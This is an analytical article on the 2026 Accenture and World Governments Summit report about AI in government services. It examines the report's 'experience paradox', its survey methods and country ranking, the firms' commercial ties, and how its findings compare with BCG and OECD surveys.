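# The Accenture and World Governments Summit report on AI in government, and the evidence for its "experience paradox"

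## What the report says and who produced it

The World Governments Summit's *Getting to the Five-Star Review* (2026) is a report about artificial intelligence (AI) in public services. The summit, a yearly meeting of ministers, officials and business leaders in Dubai, produced it with the consulting company Accenture and posted it online on 31 January 2026. Accenture then presented it at the meeting, which ran from 3 to 5 February, according to the World Governments Summit's *WGS 2026* (2026). The report's main claim is that governments are adopting AI quickly, but their services and people's satisfaction with them are lagging behind. The report calls this gap the "experience paradox". Accenture attributes this gap to agencies using AI to speed up existing procedures instead of redesigning services from scratch.

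The claim is based on two surveys in 14 countries, one of 7,250 residents and one of 4,100 frontline public employees. A resident here is anyone who uses a country's public services, citizen or not. Frontline public employees are the workers who deal with those users, for example at a tax office counter or on a benefits helpline.

The summit's page has a short summary but no survey figures. According to the summary, impact and satisfaction remain low although many governments have adopted AI, people trust services more when governments use AI to anticipate their needs, and success depends on equipping staff and on openness. The figures and the complaint about old procedures became public through interviews that Xavier Anglada, a managing director at Accenture, gave at the summit, and through news stories such as Africanews' *AI spending rising, citizen satisfaction lagging, report says*.

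The summary and the interviews make slightly different claims. In the summary, the two organisations write that AI "delivers real impact only when used proactively", a sweeping claim about what works. Anglada makes a milder claim about what governments do now. He told Alzaabi (2026) that AI is "often used to speed up old processes", as quoted in *9 in 10 UAE residents view government services as 'fully seamless'*.

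### Speeding up and redesign

One of Anglada's examples of a better way was child benefit, which illustrates the distinction well. In a country where parents have to apply, they register the birth, then have to find out that the benefit exists, look for the form, copy onto it facts that the registry took down a week earlier, attach proof and send it off. An official then checks the form and approves the payment. If the benefits agency buys a chatbot that helps parents fill in the form, fewer of them may make mistakes, and fewer may call the helpline. But every step is still there, and parents who never heard of the benefit still get nothing.

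This is speeding up, which means using AI to do an existing step of a service faster without changing the steps. Redesign means changing which steps a service has, who starts it or who decides, so that some steps disappear. In the child benefit case, the entry in the birth register could trigger the payment. Nobody would apply, so there would be no form for a chatbot to explain, and officials would look only at the cases where something does not fit. Accenture most favours this kind of redesign, called a proactive service, in which the government uses data it holds to start the service before the resident applies. Anglada's ideal is an "invisible" government, with services "so seamless that residents barely feel the effort".

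Redesign in this sense need not involve AI. To pay a benefit directly from a register entry, a government needs a link between two databases, a rule, and a law that lets the agency pay without an application. The idea therefore depends heavily on Anglada's condition that governments "have the data". AI seems to have a clearer role where eligibility is harder to determine from a record than it is for a birth.

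The line between the two is not always sharp, either. *Reimagining Public Services in the Age of AI*, an earlier Accenture report (Sisto, Darmon and colleagues, 2025), describes a welfare agency that had more than 30 phone numbers for the public. The agency merged over 20 contact centres behind a single number, and speech recognition now routes nearly 90% of the calls. The rate at which callers gave up fell by 23%. With fewer transfers, callers go through fewer steps. But Sisto and colleagues mention no change in how the agency decides callers' cases, so whether this counts as redesign depends on where one takes the service to begin and end.

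Africanews put the complaint in terms of "legacy systems". A legacy system is old software that an agency still depends on and finds hard to change or connect. Old procedures are a separate problem. An agency can run a pointless form on new software, or pay child benefit from the birth register using a 1980s database, though the old software makes this take more effort. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists outdated legacy systems among the obstacles to government AI in *Adopting and governing AI in government*, along with skills shortages and poor data governance.

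### The headline figures

Six numbers recur in the coverage of the report.

| Figure | What it describes | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | Government agencies that say they have adopted AI | Alzaabi |
| 28% | Agencies that see real improvements in service outcomes | Alzaabi |
| 35% | Public bodies that offer structured training for jobs involving AI | Africanews |
| Nearly 45% | Residents who say digital government services still need improvement | Africanews |
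| 47% | Residents who trust their government to use AI responsibly | Africanews |
| 87%, now 73% | Public employees who feel empowered, three years ago and today | Africanews |

Some of these figures are less definite than they look. Anglada described the 45% to Alzaabi as the share of residents who find digital services "frustrating or confusing", which is a harsher judgement than thinking they need improvement. Many people would say a service needs improvement even if they have no trouble using it. It is also unclear whether the 28% is a share of all agencies or only of those that have adopted AI. On the first reading, about two in five adopters have seen results from their AI, while on the second, only about one in five of all agencies has.

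Sisto and colleagues had already published four of the six February figures (70%, 35%, 28% and 47%) in November 2025, from surveys of the same size. They explain in a note that the first three come from the 4,100 employees' answers. They worded the 70% slightly differently, describing these agencies as "advanced in implementing AI technologies", which requires more than having adopted AI.

The explanation did change between the two publications. The November one argued that only half as many agencies train their people for AI as install it, and that "as a result" just 28% get better outcomes. In February Anglada took the same published figure and explained it differently, saying that AI often goes into old processes. Both explanations may be true. An agency that rebuilds a service probably has to retrain its staff as well, and an agency that provides too little training may also be one that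 adds a chatbot to an old form. But a single percentage isn't enough to separate the two causes.

Sisto and colleagues also described residents' experiences differently, writing that digital service quality in government was "on the upswing". They reported that 59% of residents called their digital experiences mostly or always good, compared with 44% in Accenture's 2022 survey, which covered fewer countries. Neither Alzaabi nor Africanews mentions this rise. It is hard to square with a paradox in which satisfaction is supposed to lag, although satisfaction that is "not keeping pace" could still be improving slowly.

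### The recommendations

Accenture first advises governments to build proactive services, as in the child benefit example. A third of the employees surveyed named a lack of skilled people as a barrier to better service, and Accenture's second recommendation is that governments train their existing staff and encourage them to use AI in their work. Anglada described to Alzaabi a "culture of experimentation" in which leaders respond to needs as they arise. On this view, money alone will not improve services, and Africanews reports that the study emphasizes leadership and structural reform.

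Africanews links the low trust figure to calls for algorithm registers, which are public lists of the automated systems a government uses, with their purpose and the data they draw on. A parent could look up, for example, whether software helped decide a benefit claim and which records it used.

The first and third recommendations are somewhat in tension. An invisible government acts on people's data before they ask, and a resident who never filled in a form has fewer chances to notice a mistake. Accenture's own surveys suggest that many residents would be uneasy about this. More than 60% doubt decisions that AI generates, according to Sisto and colleagues, and 43% list mistrust of technology or worries about privacy and security among their main problems with digital services. The remedy therefore requires a kind of trust that about half of the public lacks. Registers address this in principle,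 though perhaps few parents would consult one.

Accenture's November advice was to build a single "digital front door" organised around events such as starting a business, to let AI sort incoming cases and automate the simple ones, and to keep training staff. Automating simple cases is mostly speeding up in the sense used here, so Accenture is not against it. Aletihad's *Accenture highlights pathways for responsible AI deployment* describes a similar example from an earlier Accenture report on generative AI, which the company launched at the 2024 summit: a search engine for judges, lawyers and citizens that cuts the time to find a piece of information by 40%. By 2026 Accenture still accepted such gains but considered them too small a goal. "It's not only about automating what they had," Anglada told Euronews.

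### The two organisations behind it

The summit's page credits the report to the summit and Accenture and names no individual authors. It was one of many summit reports. Before the event, Khaleej Times' *World Governments Summit 2026 to begin February 3–5 with record participation* reported that the organisers would issue 36 "strategic reports" with outside partners. Consulting firms have long supplied much of this material. *Consultants powering knowledge at World Government Summit 2024* (2024) lists 14 such firms for that year, including Accenture, and describes most of them as long-standing partners.

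The summit is closely tied to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, founded it in 2013. In 2016, Emirates 24/7 reported, the government turned it from a forum into a year-round organisation. The World Governments Summit's leadership page lists three people, all UAE ministers. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, is chairman, and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister for AI, is one of the two vice-chairs. In Dubai Media Office's *Guided by the vision of UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid*, Al Gergawi describes the summit as bringing the vision of the UAE's leadership to life. According to the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development's *WGS 2026 partners* (2026), the summit's partners for 2026 included Dubai's transport authority, electricity and water authority, and municipality,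 as well as the telecommunications and digital government regulator.

The UAE, which hosts the summit, is among the strongest performers on the report's AI Proactivity Index, along with Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Accenture uses the index to score how well governments use AI to anticipate needs, support staff and build trust. At an early edition of the summit, Accenture announced a comparison of digital government in ten countries. Gulf News' *Six-month analysis surveyed 5,000 people for assessment* reported that the UAE came first for citizen satisfaction and third overall. Accenture and the summit also published a joint report in 2023. According to the World Governments Summit's *WGS 2023* (2023), Accenture surveyed 7,500 users of public services in 14 countries for that report, and its advice included simpler service platforms and retraining for public workers.

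Accenture sells what the report recommends. Its *Fact Sheet* puts its revenue at $74.2 billion for the year to August 2026. About a fifth of this, $15.2 billion, came from its Health & Public Service group, the slowest-growing of its five industry groups that year. Every G7 government is a client. The company describes its business as "reinvention", the word Anglada also used for what governments should do with their services.

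Accenture sells AI technology to governments as well as advice. In Amazon's *Accenture and AWS Accelerate AI-Powered Reinvention and Cloud Modernization* (2025), Accenture and Amazon's cloud division announced an expanded range of cloud and AI products for public bodies, as a first step in "reinventing citizen services". Accenture also has a contract with HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. According to The Consulting Report's *Accenture and HUMAIN Partner to Scale AI*, Accenture helps Saudi government bodies take AI from pilot projects into regular use under that contract. Accenture therefore has a commercial stake in public-sector AI in at least one of the index's top three governments, Saudi Arabia.

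None of this shows the findings are wrong. A firm with so many government clients has presumably seen many AI projects firsthand, including some that disappointed.

### How the claim hardened

The claim about old procedures became stronger as others repeated it. Anglada qualified it with "often". Africanews wrote that "many entities" focus on automating legacy systems when they could be redesigning services around citizens. Digital Watch's *Government AI investment grows while public trust falters* dropped the qualifier and said that the automation of legacy systems "outpaces meaningful service redesign". Readers could take this to mean that most governments use AI this way, but neither Anglada nor the summit's summary said so.

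Africanews and Digital Watch also wrote of rising spending on AI, though none of the six headline figures measures spending. Business Today's *Can India Challenge US & China In AI* (2026), introducing an interview with Anglada for Indian viewers, said the findings suggest India is emerging as a leader alongside the Middle East, but India is not among the 14 countries Sisto and colleagues list for the surveys.

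The change from "often" to "most" is the one that matters for judging the report, because the coverage gives no figure for how many agencies use AI mainly to do old steps faster. The 70% figure is about having AI, and the 28% figure is about getting results from it.

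## How the survey and the country ranking were made, and what they can show

Accenture's November 2025 report, by Sisto and colleagues, gives the fullest published account of the method. The surveys it describes match the February ones in size and in most headline figures, so Accenture almost certainly ran one pair of surveys and wrote it up more than once.

### Who answered

Accenture ran both surveys online in March and April 2025. One went to 7,250 people who "regularly interact with government services". The other went to 4,100 frontline employees in fields including tax, the post, border control, public health and higher education. The 14 countries were Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Spain, the UAE, the UK and the US. The answers were about ten months old by the time of the summit, a long time for questions about AI tools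 at work.

Government Transformation's *New research reveals how AI could reinvent UK public services* puts the British sample at 750 residents and 500 workers, and StateScoop's *AI can help government speed through backlogs, new Accenture report claims* puts the American sample at 1,000 residents and 300 workers. That leaves 5,500 residents and 3,300 workers for the other twelve countries. Both totals divide evenly into eleven samples of 500 residents and 300 workers, which suggests, but does not confirm, that Accenture treated Belgium and Luxembourg as a single sample.

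A "global" figure from these surveys may give Singapore, with about six million people, as much weight as Japan, with more than 120 million. Sisto and colleagues do not mention reweighting the results. Their averages cover 14 countries that Accenture chose, most of them rich and none in Africa or Latin America.

The samples are large enough for the comparisons Accenture draws from them. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four points either way, and a sample of 300 has one of nearly six. But people who answer online surveys are not a random sample. Accenture's *Public service experience through a new lens*, the Canadian edition of its report on an earlier, 2022 survey, acknowledges in a note that an online survey favours people who have internet access and are comfortable with digital forms. This matters for a study of digital government because the residents who struggle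 most with a benefits website are also the least likely to fill in a web questionnaire. Satisfaction with digital services is probably lower in the whole population than in either survey.

### Improvement in November, a paradox in February

Accenture reported in November that good digital experiences had risen from 44% to 59%, and in February it reported a paradox, but it had not simply changed its mind. Sisto and colleagues had already written, on the web page that launched the November report, that the promised returns on digital investment "remain elusive". On 12 February, a week after the summit closed, Puri and Lee (2026), in *Reinventing Public Service*, reported the rise again and added that satisfaction "continues to grow in advanced markets such as Singapore". Both work for Accenture, and Puri co-wrote the November report.

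The two accounts can describe the same answers because one is about a change and the other is mostly about a level. Satisfaction can rise from 44% to 59% and still leave about two in five residents less than satisfied. One person can also hold both views. For example, someone may renew a passport online without trouble and still find the login page frustrating. When Accenture asked residents about their problems with digital services, only 22% said they had none. If the other 78% had at least one problem and 59% called their experiences mostly or always good, then at least 37% must have said both.

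The way Accenture asked about problems probably made them look more serious. Respondents had to pick their "top 3 issues" from a list, and the shares for all the problems add up to 233%, or almost exactly three for each person who had any. Someone with one real complaint may have added two minor ones. Difficulty with navigating websites was chosen by 49%, but perhaps fewer would have said that it had ever stopped them from getting something done.

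Low satisfaction alone does not establish the paradox, which claims that AI adoption is rising and satisfaction is not rising with it. There is a satisfaction figure from 2022, but Sisto and colleagues give no earlier figure for AI adoption to compare with the 70%. They do report that 77% of public service workers say their everyday tools have changed in the past two years, and that 78% say their agency offers more digital channels. These changes need not involve AI, since a new scheduling app would count as a changed tool and a new web form as a digital channel. So nobody can tell from these surveys whether satisfaction has kept pace with AI. If the 15-point rise in satisfaction over three years is real, it is a rapid improvement and counts against the paradox.

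### Four more countries

In the spring of 2022, Accenture (2022) surveyed 5,500 consumers and 3,000 public service workers in ten countries. The 2025 surveys covered the same ten countries plus Belgium, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. If people in the added countries think better of their services than people in the original ten, the average rises even if nobody has changed their opinion, which is called a composition effect.

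Accenture has not published most of the national figures, so the size of the effect can only be illustrated. If every country counts equally and an average of 75% of residents in the four added countries called their digital experiences good, the 14 national figures add up to 14 × 59, or 826. The four added countries account for 4 × 75, or 300, which leaves 526 for the original ten, an average of 52.6%. Satisfaction in those ten countries would then have risen by about 9 points rather than 15.

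The higher the four added countries score, the more their inclusion overstates the gain among residents and understates the loss among employees. The share of employees who feel empowered fell from 87% in 2022 to 73% in 2025. If the added countries averaged 85%, the share in the original ten must have fallen to 68.2%, a drop of about 19 points instead of 14.

| Illustration | 2022, ten countries | 2025, 14 countries | Assumed average of the four added | Original ten in 2025, countries counted equally | Original ten in 2025, by likely sample size |
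|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents: digital experience mostly or always good | 44% | 59% | 75% | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Employees: feel empowered | 87% | 73% | 85% | 68.2% | 69.6% |

The last column uses the sample sizes inferred above, with only about a fifth of respondents coming from the added countries. This makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

The 75% and 85% are invented, but the two national results reported in the press are compatible with the illustration. Government Transformation reports that 58% of British residents rated their digital experiences mostly or always good, and StateScoop reports that "nearly half" of Americans called theirs generally positive. Both countries were in the 2022 survey.

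The four added countries can't have produced the whole rise on their own. If satisfaction in the original ten had stayed at 44%, the four would have had to average 96.5%, or more than 100% when weighted by likely sample size. Either satisfaction rose somewhat in the original ten, or Accenture changed something besides the set of countries.

### Different respondents, and perhaps a different question

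Accenture did change whom it surveyed. Most people in the 2022 survey dealt with government less than once a year, according to Accenture, while the 2025 survey covered people who use government services regularly. The two groups probably differ. In the 2022 results, 70% of more frequent users wanted more digital contact with government in the coming year, compared with 39% of infrequent users, according to the report's Canadian edition. People who use a website frequently tend to learn where things are, and those who find it unbearable go to the counter. On the other hand, a person who depends on a benefits office has more occasions to be let down by it. On balance, a switch to regular users seems more likely to raise a rating of digital services than to lower it.

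An older Accenture survey gives some support to this. Accenture (2019) found that 61% of people who used digital government services were satisfied with them, in a survey of five countries that were also in both later rounds. The later rounds found 44% and then 59%. The survey that found 44% included many people who rarely dealt with government, while the other two surveyed users. That difference seems a more plausible explanation for the lower figure than satisfaction collapsing in three years and recovering in the next three. The questions differed, so this is only weak evidence.

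It is also unclear whether the question's wording stayed the same between 2022 and 2025. Neither the 2022 press release nor the Canadian edition contains the 44% figure or the question behind it. Both report that 36% of respondents in 2022 found government "processes and interactions" intuitive. Sisto and colleagues, in nearly identical words, put the share at 41% in 2025. This 5-point rise is a third of the rise in the headline measure.

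The four added countries could account for the whole five-point rise. If all countries count equally, the original ten would have stayed at exactly 36% if the four new ones averaged 53.5%. If countries are weighted by likely sample size, the new ones would need to average 60%. Both figures are plausible for a group that includes the UAE, where Accenture found that 85% of residents consider government services fully seamless. So the countries Accenture surveyed twice may not have improved at all on the one question about residents' experience that can be compared directly. That would fit the February account much better than the November one.

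The figures on frustration also can't show a trend, because the questions differed. In 2022, 53% of respondents said that accessing public services was frustrating. That question covered offices and telephone lines as well as websites, whereas the 45% that Anglada gave Alzaabi is the share who now find digital public services frustrating or confusing. A longer series would help, such as the survey that the Boston Consulting Group has run every two years since 2012, according to Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*.

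The evidence for a decline among employees looks stronger. The added countries could account for the entire fall in empowerment only if just 38% of their employees felt empowered. That is hard to believe, because the group includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where Accenture also reports that 90% of staff feel encouraged to use AI. The share of employees who say they have the right tools and resources also fell, from 89% to 77% between 2022 and 2025, according to Sisto and colleagues. A change of wording could have affected one of these questions, but it would be a coincidence if it lowered both by about the same amount.

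Even so, the match is imperfect. The 2022 release describes employees as feeling empowered "by their work", while Africanews' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports only that they feel empowered. Accenture also described the 2022 group as public service workers and the later group as frontline workers, who usually have less say over their work than head-office staff. Levels also differ a good deal between countries. In 2022, only 76% of Canadian public employees felt empowered, compared with an average of 87%.

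Employees may feel less empowered for reasons other than AI. Sisto and colleagues write of backlogs and shrinking budgets, and 58% of the employees they surveyed say it is harder than ever to give consistently excellent service. In the US, the fieldwork coincided with cuts to the federal workforce, which NASCIO and Accenture's *Harnessing GenAI to Elevate the Citizen Experience* (2025) mentions as one of the pressures on state governments. (NASCIO is the association of US state chief information officers, who are in charge of their states' IT.) American workers were only about 7% of the employee sample, so they can't have moved the average by much, but other governments were short of money too. An official who has lost colleagues and started using a chatbot may well feel less empowered, and the survey can't show which change was the reason.

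### Where the 28% comes from

The February argument depends mostly on the contrast between 70% and 28%. Anglada presented that contrast as a fact about agencies, so many readers will assume that someone had checked the agencies' processing times or error rates.

The figures come from employees' answers. In the tenth note of the November report, Sisto and colleagues explain that they used an "AI maturity index" to compile scores for training (the 35%), tools (the 70%) and outcomes (the 28%). The outcomes score is based on answers about "innovation outcomes", which they don't define. The term could mean that a service improved for the people who use it, or that staff were trying out new ideas.

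The description of the 28% has since shifted towards outcomes for residents, though the data has not changed. These agencies were described in November as "delivering improved outcomes" through their AI tools, and in Anglada's interview as seeing improvements in service outcomes. Puri and Lee wrote, with some caution, that 28% "seem to be" delivering improved outcomes "for residents".

How Accenture turned scores into percentages also matters. Suppose that each employee answered five questions about outcomes, and that Accenture averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and counted everyone above 7 as reporting improved outcomes. With a cut-off of 6, the share would be higher. The same applies to tools. Sisto and colleagues do not give the questions or the cut-offs, so one can't say how much of the 42-point gap between 70% and 28% is due to differences within agencies and how much to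 a stricter test for outcomes than for tools.

Drawing conclusions about agencies from employees' answers takes a further step. Three hundred workers in a country, spread over ten fields, may work for a hundred or more bodies, and a dozen of those workers could easily come from one large tax authority. Unless Accenture grouped the answers by employer, which it does not mention, the natural reading is that 28% of employees gave answers that scored well on outcomes. The share of agencies that scored well can differ from this, because agencies with more respondents have more weight in a share of employees.

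Frontline employees are good judges of this in some ways. A benefits officer knows whether the new software finds the right rule and whether callers are angrier than last year, but may not know how long the average claimant waited, or that another department has started using AI to pick cases for fraud checks. The 28% could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the published material.

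The American part of the research, which Accenture published earlier with NASCIO, offers a useful check on the 70%. NASCIO and Accenture found that only 28% of US government workers used AI tools at least several times a week. (This is a separate finding from the other 28%.) They also surveyed 48 state chief information officers in April and May 2025 about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Just 6% described their state's use of it in citizen services as mature and scaled up. Half were running pilots or isolated projects, and most existing uses were for employees, not the public. The US is only one of 14 countries, and AI includes more than the generative kind. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that 70% of agencies are "advanced in implementing" AI.

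These results suggest a simpler explanation for weak outcomes than either of Accenture's. An agency may hold the licences and have run a pilot while most of its frontline staff still seldom use the tool. Residents would then see little benefit, whether or not the agency had trained its people or redesigned its procedures.

### What the survey can say about redesign

Accenture did not ask, in any of the questions it has published, whether a service had been redesigned, though a few questions come close. Among employees, 62% say that inefficient processes significantly or severely affect their ability to deliver core services. This confirms that many bad procedures survive, but some of these employees may work in offices without AI, and the claim about speeding up depends on what the AI is doing. Government Transformation reports that 60% of the British workers said their "tools and processes"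 had improved in the past two years. That question comes closest, but it doesn't separate better tools from better processes. An official who had been given a chatbot to explain the old child benefit form could truthfully say yes, and so could an official whose agency had abolished the form.

The residents' answers don't help much either. A better home page, or a benefit that arrives without an application, might solve the problem for the 40% who don't know where to start with digital services. NASCIO and Accenture found that 47% of American residents named slow processes as a top problem in getting government services, while only 19% of the state technology chiefs agreed. If anything, this is a reason to make services faster, but an AI tool that saves an official ten minutes may not help a resident whose file waits in a queue for six weeks.

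Accenture could easily have asked employees in agencies with AI directly whether residents now have to supply fewer documents, whether any approval is no longer required, or whether anyone receives the service without applying. Without such questions, the published survey answers provide no evidence for Anglada's "often", which may well be right but rests at most on the experience of consultants.

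The November explanation, that outcomes are poor "as a result" of too little training, did include figures. But the 35% and the 28% are separate totals, so they don't show whether the agencies that train are the ones that improve.

The published totals don't show whether agencies that train their staff are more likely to get better outcomes. If both percentages describe the same 100 agencies, 35 train their staff and 28 get better outcomes. If all 28 are among the 35, then 80% of the agencies that train get better outcomes and none of the others do. If the two groups don't overlap, none of the agencies that train get better outcomes, while 43% of the others do. The real overlap could be anywhere between these extremes. Common sense suggests it is probably nearer the first, but the totals don't establish this.

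Accenture could have narrowed this down, because it has the individual answers. Elsewhere in the report, Sisto and colleagues use them to estimate who is likely to quit, using a regression, a statistical model that relates one answer to several others. They conclude that a better experience at work can cut expected staff turnover from 20.6% to 9.7%. A similar analysis of training and outcomes would have been more informative than listing three totals.

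It would not have justified "as a result" either. The survey collected all its answers at one time, so an agency where AI worked well may have received money for training afterwards. Good managers might also explain both the training and the results. And since the same employee answers every question, someone who likes the employer may rate the training, the tools and the outcomes generously. To better test whether training improves results, Accenture would have to follow the same agencies over time, or compare offices that received training early with similar offices that received it later.

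### The AI Proactivity Index

Accenture has published much less about its ranking of governments than about the surveys. Africanews attributes the strong position of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore to sustained investment in digital infrastructure, data governance and the workforce. The summary on the World Governments Summit website does not mention the index. Neither source gives any country's score, the order of the three leading countries, the weights of the components or the kind of data behind them.

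The known components of the index raise a problem for the claim in the summit's summary that proactive use of AI "drives trust and better outcomes". If a government earns points for building trust, then governments with high scores will tend to enjoy more trust simply because of how Accenture calculates the score. Testing the claim would require scoring how proactive governments are without using trust, then checking whether trust is higher where the score is high. Accenture may have done this, but the published material gives no sign of it.

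Alongside the ranking, Alzaabi gives three national figures from the surveys. In the UAE, 85% of residents consider government services fully seamless, which the headline rounds up to "9 in 10". In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, 90% of public service workers say they are encouraged to use AI effectively, compared with 62% in Japan. With about 300 workers surveyed per country, this 28-point gap is far too large to be due to sampling error.

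The figures still show less about services than they appear to. The 85% has no counterpart from any other country, so it can't show that the UAE is ahead. The 90% measures what managers encourage, and an agency can encourage its staff to use AI every day without residents noticing. It is also unclear how the survey worded the question. NASCIO and Accenture write that just 32% of US government workers feel encouraged to use AI. If that figure came from the same question and scale, the US would be at half Japan's level, and Japan would be a strange choice for the poor performer. More likely, one figure counts everyone who agreed and the other only those who agreed strongly, or the wording differed. Either way, the two published figures can't be compared directly.

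Business Today named India as a leader although Accenture had not surveyed it, but India did do well in another ranking. On 5 February, the day the Business Today item appeared, the Washington think tank ITIF announced an index of AI in public services that covers ten countries. The research firm Public First produced it for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, with Google as sponsor, according to ITIF's *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026). India tied with Singapore for second place. It is impossible to say whether anyone mixed up the two reports.

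### Is the Gulf's lead real?

The best reason to take Accenture's ranking seriously is that Public First, a different firm using different questions, also put Saudi Arabia and Singapore near the top and Japan near the bottom. Its index gives Saudi Arabia 66 points, Singapore and India 58 each, and South Africa 55. Brazil, the UK, the US and Germany follow with between 49 and 44, and Japan (43) and France (42) come last. The UAE was not included. A readiness index by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, which ranks 195 governments on AI policy and adoption, also placed Saudi Arabia first in the Middle East and North Africa in 2025, and so ahead of the UAE, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025).

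There are good reasons why these governments might be ahead. They have money, and they make decisions centrally. A cabinet that wants two ministries to share their records doesn't have to persuade a dozen regional governments first, as it might in Germany. Roland Berger's *Industry deep dive* notes that the Saudi cabinet has designated 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and calls the region's ambition and investment momentum real. Employees have probably noticed, and the 90% who feel encouraged to use AI may be accurately reporting what their bosses tell them. Anglada similarly credits the UAE's results to "long-term investment and leadership commitment".

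But encouragement and money come before results, and the consultancies themselves see a gap between them. Roland Berger warns Gulf governments against treating their "current readiness gap" as a secondary concern. Accenture's later research found something similar. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Middle East leads on sovereign AI foundations but enterprise adoption still lags*, it concluded that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have moved quickly on national strategies, data governance and cloud computing under their own control, while organisations there still struggle to use AI on a large scale. That study covers organisations in general, not just public bodies, but a region with strong foundations and weak execution still sounds more like an example of the experience paradox than an exception to it. No opinion survey can settle how well particular services in the Gulf perform.

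People in different countries also answer surveys differently. Some tend to agree with any statement, some avoid the ends of a scale, and others choose them freely. A Japanese official and an Emirati official in identical workplaces might therefore give different answers. This would affect both Accenture's survey and Public First's, because both asked public employees to describe their own workplace online. Public First's *Methodology* gives a sample of about 300 workers per country, much like Accenture's. Because a shared bias could make the two surveys agree, the similar order at the top and bottom is weaker confirmation than it looks.

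Attitudes to AI differ between countries. Accenture's *TechVision 2025* (2025), a slide deck for an Austrian audience, charts results from the Edelman Trust Barometer, a yearly opinion survey that in this round covered 33,000 people in 28 countries. The survey found that 29% of Germans, 32% of Americans and 38% of Japanese trust AI, compared with 72% of Chinese and 77% of Indians. These figures describe trust in AI in general, but people who distrust AI will presumably distrust their government's use of it too. If the trust component of Accenture's index relies on what residents say, Germany and Japan start at a disadvantage unrelated to how their governments use AI.

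Residents also judge a service against what they are used to. Puri and Lee write that people now compare government services with their best experiences in the private sector, a standard that varies from place to place. Most residents of the UAE are foreigners, and many of them may be comparing a visa renewal in Dubai with government offices in a much poorer home country. They could sincerely describe a service as "fully seamless" that a Dane would find ordinary.

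Some respondents may also have held back criticism. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both jailed people for criticising the authorities online. Respondents there can't be sure who will see their answers to an online questionnaire about the government, and foreigners need a permit from that government to stay. Public employees have another reason to be careful, because they are asked whether their employer supports a policy that the country's leaders promote. Nobody knows how much this raises the scores. Praising a quick permit office is hardly sensitive, and many people surely mean it. But any resulting error would favour the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and probably Singapore to a lesser degree.

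The Emirati role in publishing the report could affect which results the publishers highlighted and how they defined the index, though it doesn't change the survey answers. Accenture decided what counts as "proactivity", and it presented the ranking with an organisation that a UAE minister chairs. An index that gave more weight to public registers of algorithms, or to the ease of appealing against an automated decision, might have put other countries at the top. Anyone with the weights and country scores could check how much the ranking depends on such choices.

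Survey researchers can deal with some of these problems. To correct for differences in answering style, they can also ask everyone to rate the same invented case. For example, a woman applies for a permit online, has to upload one document twice and gets an answer after nine days. If Emiratis call her experience seamless and Japanese respondents do not, researchers can use the difference to adjust the answers about real services. To encourage candour, they can give half the sample a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without exposing anyone. Neither the November report nor the coverage of the index mentions such steps.

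Relying less on opinions would be simpler. Sisto and colleagues advise agencies to track how many people complete a task online, how long a decision takes, how large the backlog is and what each contact costs. A ranking of governments on those four measures would hardly depend on how readily people in each country give top ratings.

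## What other surveys of residents and public employees found

Between 2022 and 2025, Accenture changed both the countries and the kind of people it surveyed, so its figures can't show whether residents have become more satisfied. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a competitor of Accenture, and the OECD have each surveyed people in the same countries over several years. BCG found a large fall in satisfaction, while the OECD found a small rise.

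### BCG's ten-year fall

BCG's latest survey, published in July 2026, covered 48,500 people in 44 countries (BCG, 2026). All answered online and described themselves as regular internet users. The countries include all those in Accenture's surveys except Belgium and Luxembourg, as well as much poorer ones such as Bangladesh, Kenya and Nigeria.

Carrasco and colleagues report that net satisfaction with online government services fell from 79 to 66 in the countries BCG surveyed in both 2016 and 2026. Net satisfaction is the share of people satisfied minus the share dissatisfied. Over the same period, the average share of respondents using each of the 30 services BCG asked about rose from 23% to 38%. The share who had no problem when using a service fell from 40% to 35%.

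A net score makes changes look larger, because it falls by two points when 1% of respondents switch from satisfied to dissatisfied. If every respondent were one or the other, a score of 79 would mean that 89.5% were satisfied, and a score of 66 would mean that 83% were. The 13-point fall could come from as few as 6.5% of respondents switching. Even at the lower score, at least 66% of respondents are satisfied.

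Satisfaction fell by 4.5 points between 2024 and 2026 across the 44 countries. If that figure is comparable with the ten-year figure, about two-thirds of the ten-year decline had happened by 2024, when chatbots like ChatGPT were still new in government. AI is very unlikely to have caused much of that earlier decline.

Use of the services also fell by 5.3 points in those two years, which is odd because people who have learned to renew a licence online seldom go back to the counter. The fall may reflect a change in who answered the survey. If the 2026 respondents were less used to online government than the 2024 respondents, both use and satisfaction could fall without anyone's experience having changed.

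### Satisfaction and the pace of AI

BCG also asked people about the pace of their government's AI adoption. Satisfaction with digital services was lower in countries where people tended to call the pace too slow, but BCG found no similar link where people called it too fast. In its press release, BCG (2026) concluded that governments "have more to lose" by moving too slowly than by moving too quickly.

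That conclusion assumes that more AI would make people more satisfied, which the correlation doesn't show. BCG measured impressions of pace, and most residents have no way of knowing how much AI an agency uses. Someone who has spent an hour struggling with a tax website may well decide that the government is behind on technology, including AI. The bad website would then explain both the dissatisfaction and the impression of slow pace, and buying more AI without fixing the website wouldn't make that person more satisfied. General trust in government could produce the same pattern, since people who trust their government tend to think well of both its services and its pace.

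A pattern across countries also may not hold among the people living in them. For example, the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic than countries with low trust.

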